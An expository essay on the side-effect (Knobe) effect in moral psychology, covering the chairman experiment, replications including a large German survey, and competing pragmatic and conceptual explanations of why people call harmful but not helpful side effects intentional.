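# Folk judgments of side effects and the side-effect effect

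## The chairman experiment and the terms it uses

The side-effect effect is a pattern in how people judge the foreseen side effects of someone's actions. Most people say that the person brought about a bad side effect intentionally but did not bring about a good one intentionally, even though in both cases he knew it would happen and said he did not care. Many writers call this the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who reported it in 2003. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about whether the pattern is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action or comes from people misusing that concept.

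### The two experiments

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan public park one of two brief stories, chosen at random. In the harm condition, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He just wants as much profit as he can make, so he tells the vice-president to start the program. The company does, and the environment is harmed as predicted. The help condition uses the same story but replaces "harm" with "help" and "but" with "and". The chairman says he doesn't care at all about helping the environment and only wants profit, and the program helps the environment.

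Knobe then asked whether the chairman had intentionally harmed, or helped, the environment. Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said yes, compared with 23% of those who read about the help. The percentages and test statistic in the paper fit two groups of 39, with 32 people saying yes in the harm group and 9 in the help group. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance in a sample of this size (p < .001).

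Knobe ran a second experiment to check whether the chairman result just reflected peculiar ideas about corporations and pollution. He gave 42 people in a Manhattan park a story in which a lieutenant orders a sergeant to send his squad to the top of Thompson Hill. In the harm condition, the sergeant objects that the move will take the men into the enemy's line of fire, where some of them will surely die. In the help condition, the same order takes them out of the line of fire and saves lives. Both lieutenants say that they know this, that they don't care what happens to the soldiers, and that they only want the hill. In the harm condition, 77% said that the lieutenant intentionally put the men in the line of fire, while 30% in the help condition said that he intentionally took them out of it. The gap runs in the same direction as in the chairman experiment. It is somewhat smaller (47 points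 against 59), but the groups of about twenty people are too small to read much into that difference.

Two samples of park visitors are weak evidence about people in general, but Cova reports in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* that researchers have since replicated the result in other languages and with young children.

The participants also rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the agent deserved for the harm or how much praise for the help. Knobe pooled these ratings across the two experiments. Blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to say that the agent had acted intentionally (r = .53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). He tentatively suggested that the asymmetry in blame and praise may underlie the asymmetry in judgments of intentional action. The correlation is weaker support for this than it seems, because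 it combines the harm and help stories. Any two ratings that are both higher for harm will correlate in the combined data, whether or not one affects the other.

### Ends, means and side effects

The dispute over these numbers depends on a few terms that everyday speech uses loosely. An end is what the agent ultimately wants, which for the chairman is profit. A means is what the agent does or brings about to get it, and the chairman's means is starting the program. He aims at both, so both are intended. A consequence is foreseen if the agent expects it. The chairman expects the harm because the vice-president has told him about it, but he doesn't aim at it. Feltz's *The Knobe Effect* defines a side effect as a consequence that the agent foresees and does not intend.

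We can tell that the chairman doesn't intend the harm from what he would do without it. If the engineers discovered that the program would leave the environment just as it was, he would go ahead anyway, with nothing missing from his plan, and he wouldn't look for another way to cause harm. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gives the general version of this test, which is that an intention shapes further planning in a way that a mere expectation does not. Someone who means to run a marathon, and intends to be at the track by nine in order to run it, will work out how to get there by nine. He also expects the race to wear down his sneakers, but he doesn't look for ways to wear them down or adjust his running to the state of the soles.

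Indifference alone doesn't make something a side effect. Feltz discusses a case from the philosopher Edouard Machery in which a customer, Joe, wants the largest drink in the shop and learns that it now costs a dollar more. Joe doesn't care about the dollar, but he pays it to get the drink, so on Feltz's reading the payment is a means. Knobe introduced the term "side effect" for an effect that the chairman foresaw and did not care about either way. Feltz's wider definition doesn't require indifference, so harm that the chairman deeply regretted would still be a side effect. The wider definition is more useful because later experiments vary the agent's regret.

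The last term, "intentional", means "on purpose" in plain English. It describes what someone did, whereas "intended" describes what he was aiming at. Much of the dispute is about whether someone can do something intentionally without having intended it, and ordinary usage suggests that he can. Knobe, in *Person as scientist, person as moralist* (2010), reports that when researchers ask whether the chairman "intended" to harm or to help the environment, people on the whole agree with neither. However, their answers about "intended" can still differ between the two cases. Feltz, Harris and Perez (2010), in *Actor-Observer Differences in Intentional Action Intuitions*, used a version in which the environmental effect begins ten years later, and their 95 online participants rated "intended" quite differently for harm and for help. People can disagree that the chairman intended either effect and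 still disagree less strongly about the harm.

In everyday talk, people also confuse four questions about the chairman: whether he caused the harm, whether he knew it would happen, whether he did it intentionally, and whether he deserves blame. A factory owner whose pipes leak because of an undetectable fault causes harm without knowing it. An ecologist who has read the company's plans may know exactly what harm will follow without causing any of it. People sometimes blame someone for an act they consider unintentional. Feltz describes an experiment of Knobe's in which 96% of participants said that a drunk driver killed a family of five unintentionally, yet they gave him an average of 5.3 out of 6 for blame. An expert marksman hits the bull's-eye intentionally, but nobody blames him for it.

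In both chairman stories, the chairman gives the order that leads to the effect, and he knows beforehand that it will. The stories differ only in whether the effect is good or bad, and therefore in whether he might deserve praise or blame. People's judgments about cause and knowledge also show asymmetries, even though the text gives the chairman the same causal role and knowledge in each story.

### Why philosophers did not expect this

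Philosophers of action disagreed before 2003 about whether a person must intend a side effect to bring it about intentionally. According to what Bratman named the Simple View, a person does something intentionally only if he intends to do it. The chairman intends neither to harm nor to help the environment, so on this view he does neither intentionally. Feltz and colleagues list Adams and McCann among the philosophers who claimed that ordinary intuitions support the Simple View. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 82% of participants who said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

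Alfred Mele had taken a similar position in 2001, arguing that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, but he withdrew the view in response to an early version of Knobe's paper. Knobe had also come close to this position in 1997, when he and the psychologist Bertram Malle concluded that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was specifically trying to bring it about. He now called that conclusion "too hasty".

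Bratman had rejected the Simple View much earlier, with an argument that does not depend on whether outcomes are good or bad. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, guiding a missile toward a target with each hand. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the player knows he cannot hit both, because the machines shut down if he is about to hit both. Each shot is hard, so it makes sense to try for both. He hits target 1 through skill, in just the way he was trying to, so Bratman argues that he hits it intentionally.

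If the Simple View is true, then the player must have intended to hit target 1. He had the same attitude to target 2, so he must have intended to hit that too. But it is irrational to intend two things that one knows cannot both happen, because intentions are meant to fit together into a plan, and the player isn't being irrational. So he did not intend to hit either target in particular, even though he hit one of them intentionally, and the Simple View is false.

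A defender of the Simple View can reply that all the player did intentionally was hit one or the other of the two targets. Bratman answers that the player tracked each target separately and stopped trying to hit target 1 because he saw that he had hit that particular target. *Consistency Among Intentions and the ‘Simple View’* contends that Bratman's argument fails, although its author also thinks the Simple View is false, for other reasons.

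Because Bratman distinguishes intending to do something from doing it intentionally, he can count some side effects as intentional. If the runner's sneakers are a family heirloom and he notices as he runs that he is wearing them down, Bratman thinks we would say that he wears them down intentionally, even though he doesn't intend to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives another example, adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realizes that the water contains poison. He poisons the people inside intentionally, without intending or wanting to harm them.

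Bratman's conditions for intentional action treat the two chairmen alike, as does the Simple View. Bratman deliberately left his conditions incomplete, and asked in passing whether the agent must be "not indifferent" to the effect. If so, neither chairman acts intentionally with respect to the environment, since neither cares about it, but if foresight is enough, both do. Nobody in this debate had proposed a rule under which changing "harm" to "help" would change the answer.

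Bratman came close to describing such an asymmetry. He held that we use the word "intentional" partly to pick out conduct for which people are responsible, and he cited the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's remark, which concerns only bad consequences, that we cannot escape responsibility for those we foresaw by pleading that we did not desire them. Knobe credits Gilbert Harman's 1976 work with the idea that judgments of intentionality can depend on how the person judging feels about the side effect. Knobe later explained that the asymmetry was still a surprise because whether behavior is intentional had seemed to depend only on the agent's mental states.

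### The puzzle in three claims

Knobe did not treat his participants as the final authority. Most people might call a side effect intentional and be wrong. With that possibility open, the difficulty comes down to three claims, each of them plausible by itself:

- The two chairmen have the same attitude to what their programs will do to the environment.
- Whether an agent brings about an effect intentionally depends only on his mind, so long as his control over the outcome is the same.
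- The majority answers are both correct, as answers to the same question: one chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and the other did not help it intentionally.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. If the correct answer depends only on the chairman's state of mind, and his state of mind is the same in both cases, then the correct answer must be the same too.

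A good deal depends on which claim goes. If the majority is simply making a mistake about the harm, the experiment is a lesson in how moral feeling disturbs a judgment about someone's mind, and theories of intentional action can stay as they were. If the mind is not all that matters, then moral judgment may be part of the concept itself, and a jury that asks whether a defendant acted intentionally may already be judging how bad the act was. Most of the explanations that Cova reviews fall into five families:

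- Those who think that the attitudes differ reject the claim that the chairmen are alike, because readers take the first one to want the harm, or at least to accept it as a cost, whatever he says.
- Those who suspect bias deny that both answers are correct, because the urge to blame the chairman leads people to call the harm intentional when it wasn't.
- Those who look to the conventions of conversation also deny that both answers are correct, at least taken literally, because people say "intentionally" in order to convey that he is to blame.
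- Those who find several meanings in "intentionally" accept both answers but deny that they answer the same question, since the word may mean something like "knowingly" in one story and "out of a desire to" in the other.
- Those who appeal to norms or to an evaluative concept, Knobe among them, give up the claim that only the agent's mind matters, because what he ought to do or care about helps to settle whether he acted intentionally.

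## How large the effect is and who shows it

The most precise estimate of the effect comes from Germany. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave shortened versions of the two chairman stories to a random sample of 2,295 people from a long-running national household survey. Each person read one story. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the help, 7.5% said he helped it intentionally. The gap is 83 points (95% confidence interval 80.6 to 85.2), compared with 59 points among Knobe's park visitors.

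Knobe assigned his stories at random, so his comparison between harm and help is fair. But his park visitors were a convenience sample (people who happened to be at hand), as were the students and online workers in most later studies, and making such a sample bigger doesn't make it more representative. These samples can show that the effect exists, but any claim about its size in a population depends on random sampling. Before Schmidt-Petri and colleagues' study, researchers had already put both stories to a nationally representative sample of 295 Americans, so the paper's claim that all previous studies used convenience samples is slightly too strong.

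None of the earlier studies in their comparison had a higher share of people calling the harm intentional, and only one had a lower share calling the help intentional. This may be partly due to the wording or the language rather than the sampling, though the team sees no reason to think that the German word, "absichtlich", works differently from "intentionally". Even within Germany the figures vary a lot. In *Attribution of Externalities*, Utikal and Fischbacher (2014) asked 180 people in a laboratory at the University of Konstanz about both chairmen, and 64% called the harm intentional and 22% the help. Those people had just played a series of games for money and they answered both questions, so the sample isn't the only difference.

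The German respondents also rated blame or praise from 1 (none) to 6. Blame averaged 5.18 and praise 2.44. Within each story, these ratings went together with judgments of intentionality, a question Knobe's pooled correlation had left open. People who thought the chairman harmed the environment intentionally gave him an average of 5.34 for blame, and those who thought he didn't gave him 3.70. For praise, the averages were 3.90 among people who thought he helped the environment intentionally and 2.32 among those who thought he didn't. We still can't tell which judgment influences the other, especially as the question about blame or praise came first. Judgments of intentionality also don't fully account for the difference between blame and praise, because among people who gave the same answer about intentionality, blame still exceeded praise by about 1.4 points, roughly half of the overall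 gap.

### Which groups differ

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predict a stronger or weaker effect. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of how much each group differs from otherwise similar people outside it.

| Group | Calling the harm intentional | Calling the help intentional | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation immigrants (compared with natives) | −9.6 | +10.7 | −20.3 |
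| People with children under 9 | −1.4 | +11.6 | −13.0 |
| Managers | +4.6 | −6.0 | +10.7 |
| Members of a religious community | −5.3 | +1.8 | −7.1 |
| Women | +2.5 | −2.2 | +4.7 |

These analyses are exploratory. The researchers had no strong prior hypotheses about who would differ, didn't correct for the number of tests, and say the associations need confirming in new samples. These limits matter most for the difference between women and men, which passes only a 10% significance threshold. The model has 18 predictors, so about two would pass that threshold by chance. Gender and religion both drop out of a simpler model that keeps only the strongest predictors. There is better evidence that women *blame* the harmful chairman more than men do, by about a quarter of a point on the six-point scale.

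The difference for first-generation immigrants is the largest and one of the better supported. The researchers suggest that it might reflect different moral norms or weaker German. The pattern fits the language explanation quite well, since people who sometimes misread a story or question will say "yes" less often where most people say "yes" and more often where most say "no". Second-generation immigrants answered much as natives did, which fits both the language explanation and a gradual change in norms. The researchers also suggest that managers find it easier to see the decision from the chairman's point of view, but this is a guess, and managers didn't blame or praise him noticeably more or less than other people did.

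Personal characteristics change the overall result little. Adding them all to the statistical model does not improve its fit after adjusting for their number, and which story a person read accounts for nearly everything the model can explain. The model predicts the weakest effect for religious men who are first-generation immigrants with young children, but even in this group it predicts that 71% would call the harm intentional and 43% would call the help intentional. For native women in management with no religious affiliation, it predicts 97% and 1%. The sample contains too few people in either group to check these predictions directly.

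Schmidt-Petri and colleagues also warn that a typical psychology class, perhaps three-quarters women, will give biased results. By their own estimate, though, raising the share of women from half to three-quarters would widen the gap between harm and help by only about one point.

### Whether the variation rules out a single explanation

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude from these differences that "one true explanation almost certainly does not exist". They reason that no single account can be right about everybody, because some people don't show the effect and its strength varies from group to group.

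An account on which everyone must give the majority answers cannot be right, but people can give different answers while reasoning in the same way. Suppose everyone called a side effect intentional whenever the agent ought to have tried to avoid it. People who disagree about what companies owe the environment would then disagree about the chairman, and the same rule would explain both answers. The researchers grant that their design can't reveal how individuals reason, and that it rules out none of the existing theories as an explanation of why *some* people show the effect.

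Misunderstanding could account for some of the variation as well. Hernández-Conde and Vicente (2025), in *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals*, asked 39 people to sort 12 short scenarios by whether an outcome was a means to the agent's end or a side effect. Participants got 24% of the answers wrong, even after seeing an example of each. If people make mistakes at anything like that rate when reading about the chairman, those mistakes alone could explain a minority of 8 or 10%.

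Each German read only one story, so no individual's answers to the two can be compared. But if 90.5% would say "yes" to the harm and 92.5% would say "no" to the help, then at least 83% must give both of those answers (90.5 + 92.5 − 100), and at most 90.5% can. So between about one in ten and one in six Germans would depart from the usual pattern, assuming that reading one story wouldn't change their answer to the other.

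### Replications and other populations

Earlier large replications had similar results. In 2018 Richard Klein and colleagues published Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments according to plans fixed in advance. They found a larger effect for the chairman stories than Knobe originally had. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues cite a similar project in experimental philosophy, led by Florian Cova, when they describe the effect as robust.

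The cross-cultural evidence is weaker than the list of languages studied would suggest. Knobe and Burra found the asymmetry among Hindi speakers, but Schmidt-Petri and colleagues point out that these were students in South Asian clubs at Princeton and Yale. The result is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the English word "intentionally", but weak evidence about people in India. Leslie, Knobe and Cohen found the effect in young children, who presumably have few settled views about corporate responsibility. The German sample included no children or adolescents, so it can't add to this finding.

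Many autistic people find it harder to work out what others think and want, which makes their answers an interesting test of the effect. In 2011 Zalla and Leboyer tested 20 autistic adults and found that their ratings of blame and praise were less closely related to their judgments of intentionality than other people's were. Hernández-Conde and Vicente repeated the comparison with 99 autistic and 99 non-autistic adults. Of the autistic participants, 92% called the harm to the environment intentional and 13% called the help intentional, compared with 82% and 12% of the non-autistic participants.

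The same people also read about a mayor whose new street furniture makes the city more modern but also uglier (or more beautiful), and a candidate whose campaign argument leaves voters with a false (or true) idea of the economy. Both groups showed the asymmetry in these stories too, though the sizes varied:

| Side effect | Autistic: bad / good | Non-autistic: bad / good |
|---|---|---|
| Environment harmed / helped | 92% / 13% | 82% / 12% |
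| City uglier / more beautiful | 85% / 31% | 65% / 34% |
| Voters misled / correctly informed | 87% / 53% | 74% / 26% |

Hernández-Conde and Vicente conclude that autistic people show a stronger effect overall, but it's hard to be confident about this. The gap was larger in the autistic group for the stories about the environment and the city but smaller for the one about voters, and only two of the differences between the groups were statistically significant. The groups also differed in other ways. The autistic participants were native English speakers recruited and paid through an online platform, whereas the others were unpaid students and professors at Spanish universities, mostly native Spanish speakers, who read the stories in English. It is safer to conclude that autistic adults clearly show the effect, and that in the original story they show it about as strongly as other people.

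In the story about the city, autistic participants often called the effect intentional without condemning it. Among those who read that the city became uglier, 85% said the mayor worsened its looks intentionally, but only 27% judged his decision to be wrong. Zalla and Leboyer's finding about praise was not replicated. In their experiment, 17% of autistic participants praised the helpful chairman, compared with 43% of the others. In the newer, larger experiment, the figures were 64% and 61%.

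The asymmetry isn't peculiar to the chairman story, which many researchers have used in some form, and it can appear when the same person judges both harm and help. In two English experiments, 78 and then 52 psychology students each judged 24 different stories, some with harmful side effects and some with helpful ones. The agents said that they were not *able* to be concerned about the side effect, which sounds less callous than not caring. The students still rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, whether the agent's character was good or bad. They also rated harm as more intentional when the agent was bad, and help as more intentional when the agent was good.

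### A game with real money

These results all depend on what people say about imaginary agents. Utikal and Fischbacher wanted a version that avoided the word "intentionally", so they turned the chairman's decision into a game with three players. The first player, in the chairman's role, can keep or change an existing division of points between himself and a second player. Changing it always earns him 10 points and either harms or benefits the second player, who has no say. A third player then moves points between the other two, in either direction, without losing any points himself.

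The final division is the same whether the first player reached it by harming or by helping. Utikal and Fischbacher also had the third player redistribute that division when nobody had chosen it, to separate reactions to the first player's conduct from a wish to even things out. They measured punishment as how much worse the first player does after harming than in this control game, and reward as how much better he does after helping. All 60 people in the third player's role judged a setting in which the first player ends up richer than the second. Of these, 25 also judged a setting in which he ends up poorer, and the other 35 also judged one in which he ends up poorer but his help is much larger.

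| Setting | Loss from harm / gain from help | Punishment | Reward | First players who harmed / helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer actor, small help | 20 / 10 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 53% / 83% |
| Poorer actor, small help | 20 / 10 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 76% / 92% |
| Poorer actor, large help | 20 / 40 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 83% / 77% |

When the actor was richer, people punished harm and barely rewarded help, much as they blame the chairman who causes harm but don't praise the one who helps. When he was poorer and the help was small, they did not reliably punish harm or reward help. When he was poorer and the help was large, they rewarded help and did not punish harm, which Utikal and Fischbacher describe as a reversal of the Knobe effect.

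Their explanation is that people reward and punish what an action reveals about the person, an idea they take from a 1998 model by the economist David Levine. If nearly everyone would harm the other player in a situation, doing so is weak evidence of selfishness. Consistent with this, punishment was heaviest where only 53% of first players chose to harm, and reward was highest where the fewest chose to help. But there were only three settings, and the share of people who harmed or helped changed along with the actor's wealth and the size of the help, so it's difficult to tell which of these affected the punishments and rewards.

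The statistics are also weaker than the word "reversal" implies. Utikal and Fischbacher compare how the first player fares after harming with how he fares after helping. That difference could be large even if people punished and rewarded equally. A direct test would compare the size of the punishment with the size of the reward, but they don't report one. The stakes were also tiny, since a point was worth one euro cent and the heaviest average punishment was about five cents. Most importantly, the game measures something like blame and praise, so it can't show whether the third players thought the harm was intentional.

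Utikal and Fischbacher went back to stories to check that. They gave 97 people a version in which a small fast-food restaurant launches a new burger that will either harm or help the McDonald's next door. Only 27% called the harm intentional, compared with 64% for the original chairman, and 15% called the help intentional. They attribute the drop to the restaurant's weaker economic position. It could just as easily occur because taking customers from a rival by selling a better burger is ordinary competition, which few people think is wrong. In another version, given to 82 people, they kept the original chairman but left out his remark about not caring. This made almost no difference, with 66% calling the harm intentional and 24% the help.

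### The people who answer differently

The 180 people in Konstanz judged both of the original stories, so we can see how each person's answers combined. Just under half (48%) gave the usual pair of answers, that the harm was intentional and the help was not. Another 30% said that neither was intentional, 16% said that both were, and the remaining 6% said that only the help was. Nearly half of this group therefore treated the two chairmen alike, a far larger share than the German survey's results allow for the population as a whole. Answering the two questions together may have encouraged some people to be consistent.

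Personality might explain some of the disagreement. Feltz and Cokely reported that extraverts show a larger asymmetry than introverts, but Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found no such link in Germany for extraversion or any of the other four broad personality traits they measured. These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the representative American sample, the correlation between extraversion and the size of a person's asymmetry was .20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Those participants judged both stories on a seven-point scale, which could register small differences between people. In the German survey, each person gave a single yes-or-no answer and more than 90% answered the same way, so a weak influence of personality would have been hard to detect.

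## Whether people agree on what "intentionally" means

When the people in Konstanz judged both chairmen, nearly half gave the same answer for each, so the participants may not all have used "intentionally" in the same way. Many of those who gave the usual answers may also not have meant them literally. On either explanation, the asymmetry comes from language. People might see the two chairmen's minds as exactly alike and still answer differently about them, either because of what "intentionally" suggests in conversation or because the word has more than one sense.

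### The excuse people avoid giving

Someone who breaks a neighbor's vase and says "I didn't do it intentionally" is describing her state of mind and also asking the neighbor not to blame her. Philosophers call this implied request a conversational implicature, which is something a remark conveys beyond what it literally says. For example, "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others stayed, although it would still be true if everyone had gone.

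In 2004 the philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman used this idea to explain the chairman experiment. They had a theory to protect. Adams and Steadman defend the Simple View, on which nobody does anything intentionally without intending it, and they doubt that surveys can get at the core of an ordinary concept. Their explanation can be set out in five premises:

1. By people's own concept, the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, because he didn't intend to.
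2. Saying that someone didn't do a bad thing intentionally suggests that he isn't to blame, unless the speaker adds that he is.
3. Most people think the chairman is to blame for the harm.
4. A yes-or-no question gives them no room to add this.
5. People would rather give an answer that is literally false than a true one that seems to excuse him.

So they say he harmed the environment intentionally. The help story creates no such conflict, because "he didn't help it intentionally" suggests that he deserves no credit, and most people agree.

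Only premise 1 is in dispute. People who sincerely believed that the harm was intentional could also accept premises 2 to 4, and they would answer "yes" too. To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases in which they predict different answers. If Adams and Steadman are right, people who can blame the chairman in some other way should mostly stop saying that he harmed the environment intentionally. The asymmetry should also disappear when the question avoids the word "intentionally". And people who don't blame an agent have no reason to avoid suggesting that the agent has an excuse, so they shouldn't call the harm intentional.

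Some evidence already counts against the last prediction. Most of the autistic participants who read Hernández-Conde and Vicente's story about a city becoming uglier called that effect intentional without condemning the mayor's decision. Some of them might still have blamed him for the ugliness while approving of the decision as a whole.

Knobe accepted that his first experiments couldn't exclude an implicature, so he looked for a question that didn't use the word "intentionally". If a man trips on his way to get a beer, it sounds wrong to say that he "tripped in order to get a beer", probably because we use "in order to" only for things people do intentionally. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe therefore asked 77 people in a Manhattan park how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed (or helped) the environment "in order to increase profits". On a scale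 from −3 ("sounds wrong") to +3 ("sounds right"), the average was +0.6 for harm and −1 for help. Saying that a sentence sounds wrong doesn't excuse the chairman, so the implicature can't easily explain this difference. However, the average for harm is only slightly above the midpoint, which is weaker support than the 82% who had called the harm intentional.

In a second experiment, Knobe asked some people whether the chairman acted "intentionally" and others whether it was his "intention" to harm or help. The experiment had 63 participants in four groups of only about sixteen people each.

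| Question | Harm: "yes" | Help: "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Did he do it intentionally? | 87% | 20% |
| Was it his intention? | 29% | 0% |

This is awkward for Adams and Steadman, because "it wasn't his intention to hurt anyone" is an equally familiar excuse, and people who were only avoiding excuses should have avoided it too. Adams and Steadman could reply that a question about someone's "intention" is so plainly about his aims that people find it harder to stretch the truth.

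### An attempt to cancel the effect

A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, as in "Some of the guests have left, in fact all of them". So if people call the chairman's side effect intentional only because denying it sounds like an excuse, they should be willing to deny it once they can add that he is to blame. Adams and Steadman tried this, as did the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski, but neither pair managed to cancel the effect. Lindauer and Southwood argued in *How to cancel the Knobe effect* (2021) that cancelling it requires giving people the chance to condemn the chairman strongly enough.

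In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler describe Lindauer and Southwood's experiment before challenging it. Participants in three groups each rated their agreement with one statement on a seven-point scale. One group read the harm story and rated "The chairman didn't intentionally harm the environment". Another read the help story and rated the same sentence with "help" in place of "harm". The third group also read the harm story, but their statement followed the denial with a "but" and three further claims: that he did the harm knowingly, was morally responsible for it and deserved blame.

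The first two groups showed the usual asymmetry. The third group agreed with the longer statement, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the people who rated the plain denial about help. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that they had canceled the effect.

Their conclusion depends on people having agreed with each part of the longer statement. But someone who thinks the chairman is to blame, and who can only accept or reject the whole thing, may well accept it for the sake of the second half. Sytsma and colleagues tested this in three experiments, all with the harm story. They combined the two halves in every possible way:

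| Statement | Did he harm it intentionally? | Did he harm it knowingly, and is he responsible and to blame? | Joined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional and to blame | yes | yes | "and" |
| Not intentional but to blame | no | yes | "but" |
| Intentional but not to blame | yes | no | "but" |
| Not intentional and not to blame | no | no | "and" |

In the first experiment, 67 people ranked all four statements by how much they agreed with them. One statement, "not intentional but to blame", let people condemn the chairman without saying that he acted intentionally. If Lindauer and Southwood are right, it should have been the most common first choice. Only 21% ranked it first, while 52% ranked "intentional and to blame" first. Between these two statements, 66% ranked "intentional and to blame" higher.

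The remaining 27% ranked first a statement denying that the chairman knew about the harm, though the story makes clear that he did. Some of them were probably confused or careless; the researchers recruited participants by advertising a free personality test on Google. Careless ranking is more likely to hide a real preference than to create one, so the main result stands. But the third who preferred "not intentional but to blame" is larger than the minority who usually deny that the harm was intentional, so a wish not to excuse the chairman may still affect some people's answers.

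The second experiment used ratings from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Fifty people rated all four statements, and another 200 rated just one each, 50 per statement. If people accept "intentional and to blame" only because they have no other way to condemn him, they should agree with it less when they also see the alternatives. Its ratings hardly differed between people who saw all four statements and people who saw only that one (p = .81). With groups of 50, this makes a large drop unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. Of those who saw all four, 80% agreed with it.

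They also rated it higher on average than "not intentional but to blame", but the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker. Among the people who saw all four statements, the difference was not significant at the usual .05 level, even on a one-tailed test (p = .068), which counts only differences in the expected direction. It was significant on a one-tailed test (p = .034) when the researchers added the people who had seen one statement each.

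In the third experiment, 54 people rated their agreement with a statement that the chairman harmed the environment knowingly and should be blamed, and then with "The chairman intentionally harmed the environment". Those who agreed with the first statement had already blamed him, so they could deny that he acted intentionally without seeming to excuse him. But all of them either agreed with the second statement or were neutral about it.

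This is the simplest of the three tests, but its result is surprisingly uniform. In the German survey, the minority who said that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally still gave him a fair amount of blame, so we would expect a few people among 54 to do the same. Perhaps agreeing that he should be blamed made people more willing to agree with the next accusation. Since everyone rated the statements in the same order, we can't tell whether it did.

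### What is left of the pragmatic explanation

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that most people call the harm intentional just to avoid excusing the chairman. Adams and Steadman also suggested that people want to condemn his indifference and know that "intentionally" makes the condemnation stronger. This slightly different motive is harder to test, because someone who wants to condemn him as harshly as possible will prefer "intentional and to blame" even when a milder way of blaming him is available. But Lindauer and Southwood can't easily use it to defend their view, because their experiment supports that view only if the longer statement let people condemn the chairman as strongly as they wanted.

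Wagner (2014), in *Explaining the Knobe effect*, agrees that participants are really making moral judgments, but points out that the asymmetry then lies in those judgments. We still need to know why people blame one chairman and don't praise the other when both have the same priorities. She argues that both reactions are negative. Each chairman puts profit above the environment, which most people find unacceptable, so they blame him for a bad result and refuse him credit for a good one.

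Wagner also thinks that both chairmen acted intentionally, so the answer people usually give about help is literally false. Adams and Steadman think that neither did, which would make the usual answer about harm the false one. All the attempts at cancellation described above used the harm story, so they are poor tests of Wagner's version. To test it, researchers would have to let people say that the chairman deserves no credit and then see whether they would say that he helped intentionally.

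Lindauer and Southwood's basic observation holds up. Sytsma and colleagues also found that people agree that the chairman "didn't intentionally harm the environment, but" is to blame. This fits Guglielmo and Malle's finding that most people, given several descriptions to choose from, pick "knowingly harmed" as the most accurate. Puzzlingly, half of the people who rated all four statements agreed both that he harmed the environment intentionally and is to blame, and that he did *not* harm it intentionally but is to blame. Only 18% accepted both "intentional and to blame" and "intentional but not to blame", so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

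One possible explanation is that people read "not … but" as "not merely". "It isn't warm but scorching", for example, doesn't deny that it is at least warm. On this reading, the statement means that the chairman did something even worse than harming the environment intentionally. But the statement repeats the subject ("but *he* knowingly harmed"), which makes this reading less likely. "It isn't warm, but it is scorching" sounds odd for the same reason.

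It seems more likely to me that the contrast changes how people understand "intentionally". In "he didn't do it intentionally, but he did it knowingly", the word has to mean something more than "knowingly", such as wanting the harm or using it as a means. Without that contrast, people can take it more broadly. Sytsma and colleagues consider this explanation, but find it surprising that people would switch between two senses on the same screen. But people do sometimes switch that quickly. They can agree that a mild curry straight off the stove is "hot", and also that it is "not hot, only scalding", because the contrast with "scalding" makes "hot" mean spicy.

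### Several meanings and a mixture of readers

Nichols and Ulatowski proposed in 2007 that people differ in what they mean by "intentionally". Sytsma and colleagues report that Nichols and Ulatowski asked participants to explain their answers about the chairman. People who said he didn't act intentionally tended to talk about his motive, while those who said he acted intentionally tended to mention that he knew what would happen. This suggests that the word has one sense tied to desire and another tied to foresight.

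These explanations are incomplete, because the helpful chairman also knew what would happen. If a person calls the harm intentional "because he knew" but says that the help wasn't intentional, the chairman's knowledge can't be the only reason for their answers.

It's easy to think that a mixture of the two senses would produce the asymmetry, but it wouldn't. Suppose 60% of people always use the foresight sense and 40% always use the desire sense. The first group says "yes" to both stories and the second says "no" to both, so 60% call the harm intentional and 60% call the help intentional. Changing the shares raises or lowers both figures together. A gap appears only if some people switch senses between the stories. Here is an example with invented shares:

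| Type of reader | Share | Harm intentional? | Help intentional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight is always enough | 10% | yes | yes |
| Desire is always needed | 15% | no | no |
| Foresight is enough for harm, desire is needed for help | 75% | yes | no |
| **Total saying "yes"** | | **85%** | **10%** |

The gap of 75 points is the share of people who call only the harm intentional, minus any who call only the help intentional. In Konstanz, for example, 48% called only the harm intentional and 6% called only the help intentional, which gives a gap of 42 points.

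Averages on a rating scale can hide a mixture of answers in the same way. Knobe's average of +0.6 for "harmed the environment in order to increase profits" might mean that most people answered near the middle of the scale, but the average would be the same if 60% had answered +3 and 40% had answered −3.

So fixed differences in meaning can account for the minorities, but the asymmetry comes from the people who switch. The psychologist Fiery Cushman and Alfred Mele allowed for this when they proposed "two and a half" folk concepts of intentional action. On one concept foresight is enough, and on another desire is necessary. The "half" belongs to people who require desire in general but accept foresight when the act is morally bad. This describes the switch but doesn't explain it. Cushman and Mele also tested 16 cases and found that their order affected people's answers, though the asymmetry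 remained. The order effects suggest that people's standards for the word are somewhat flexible.

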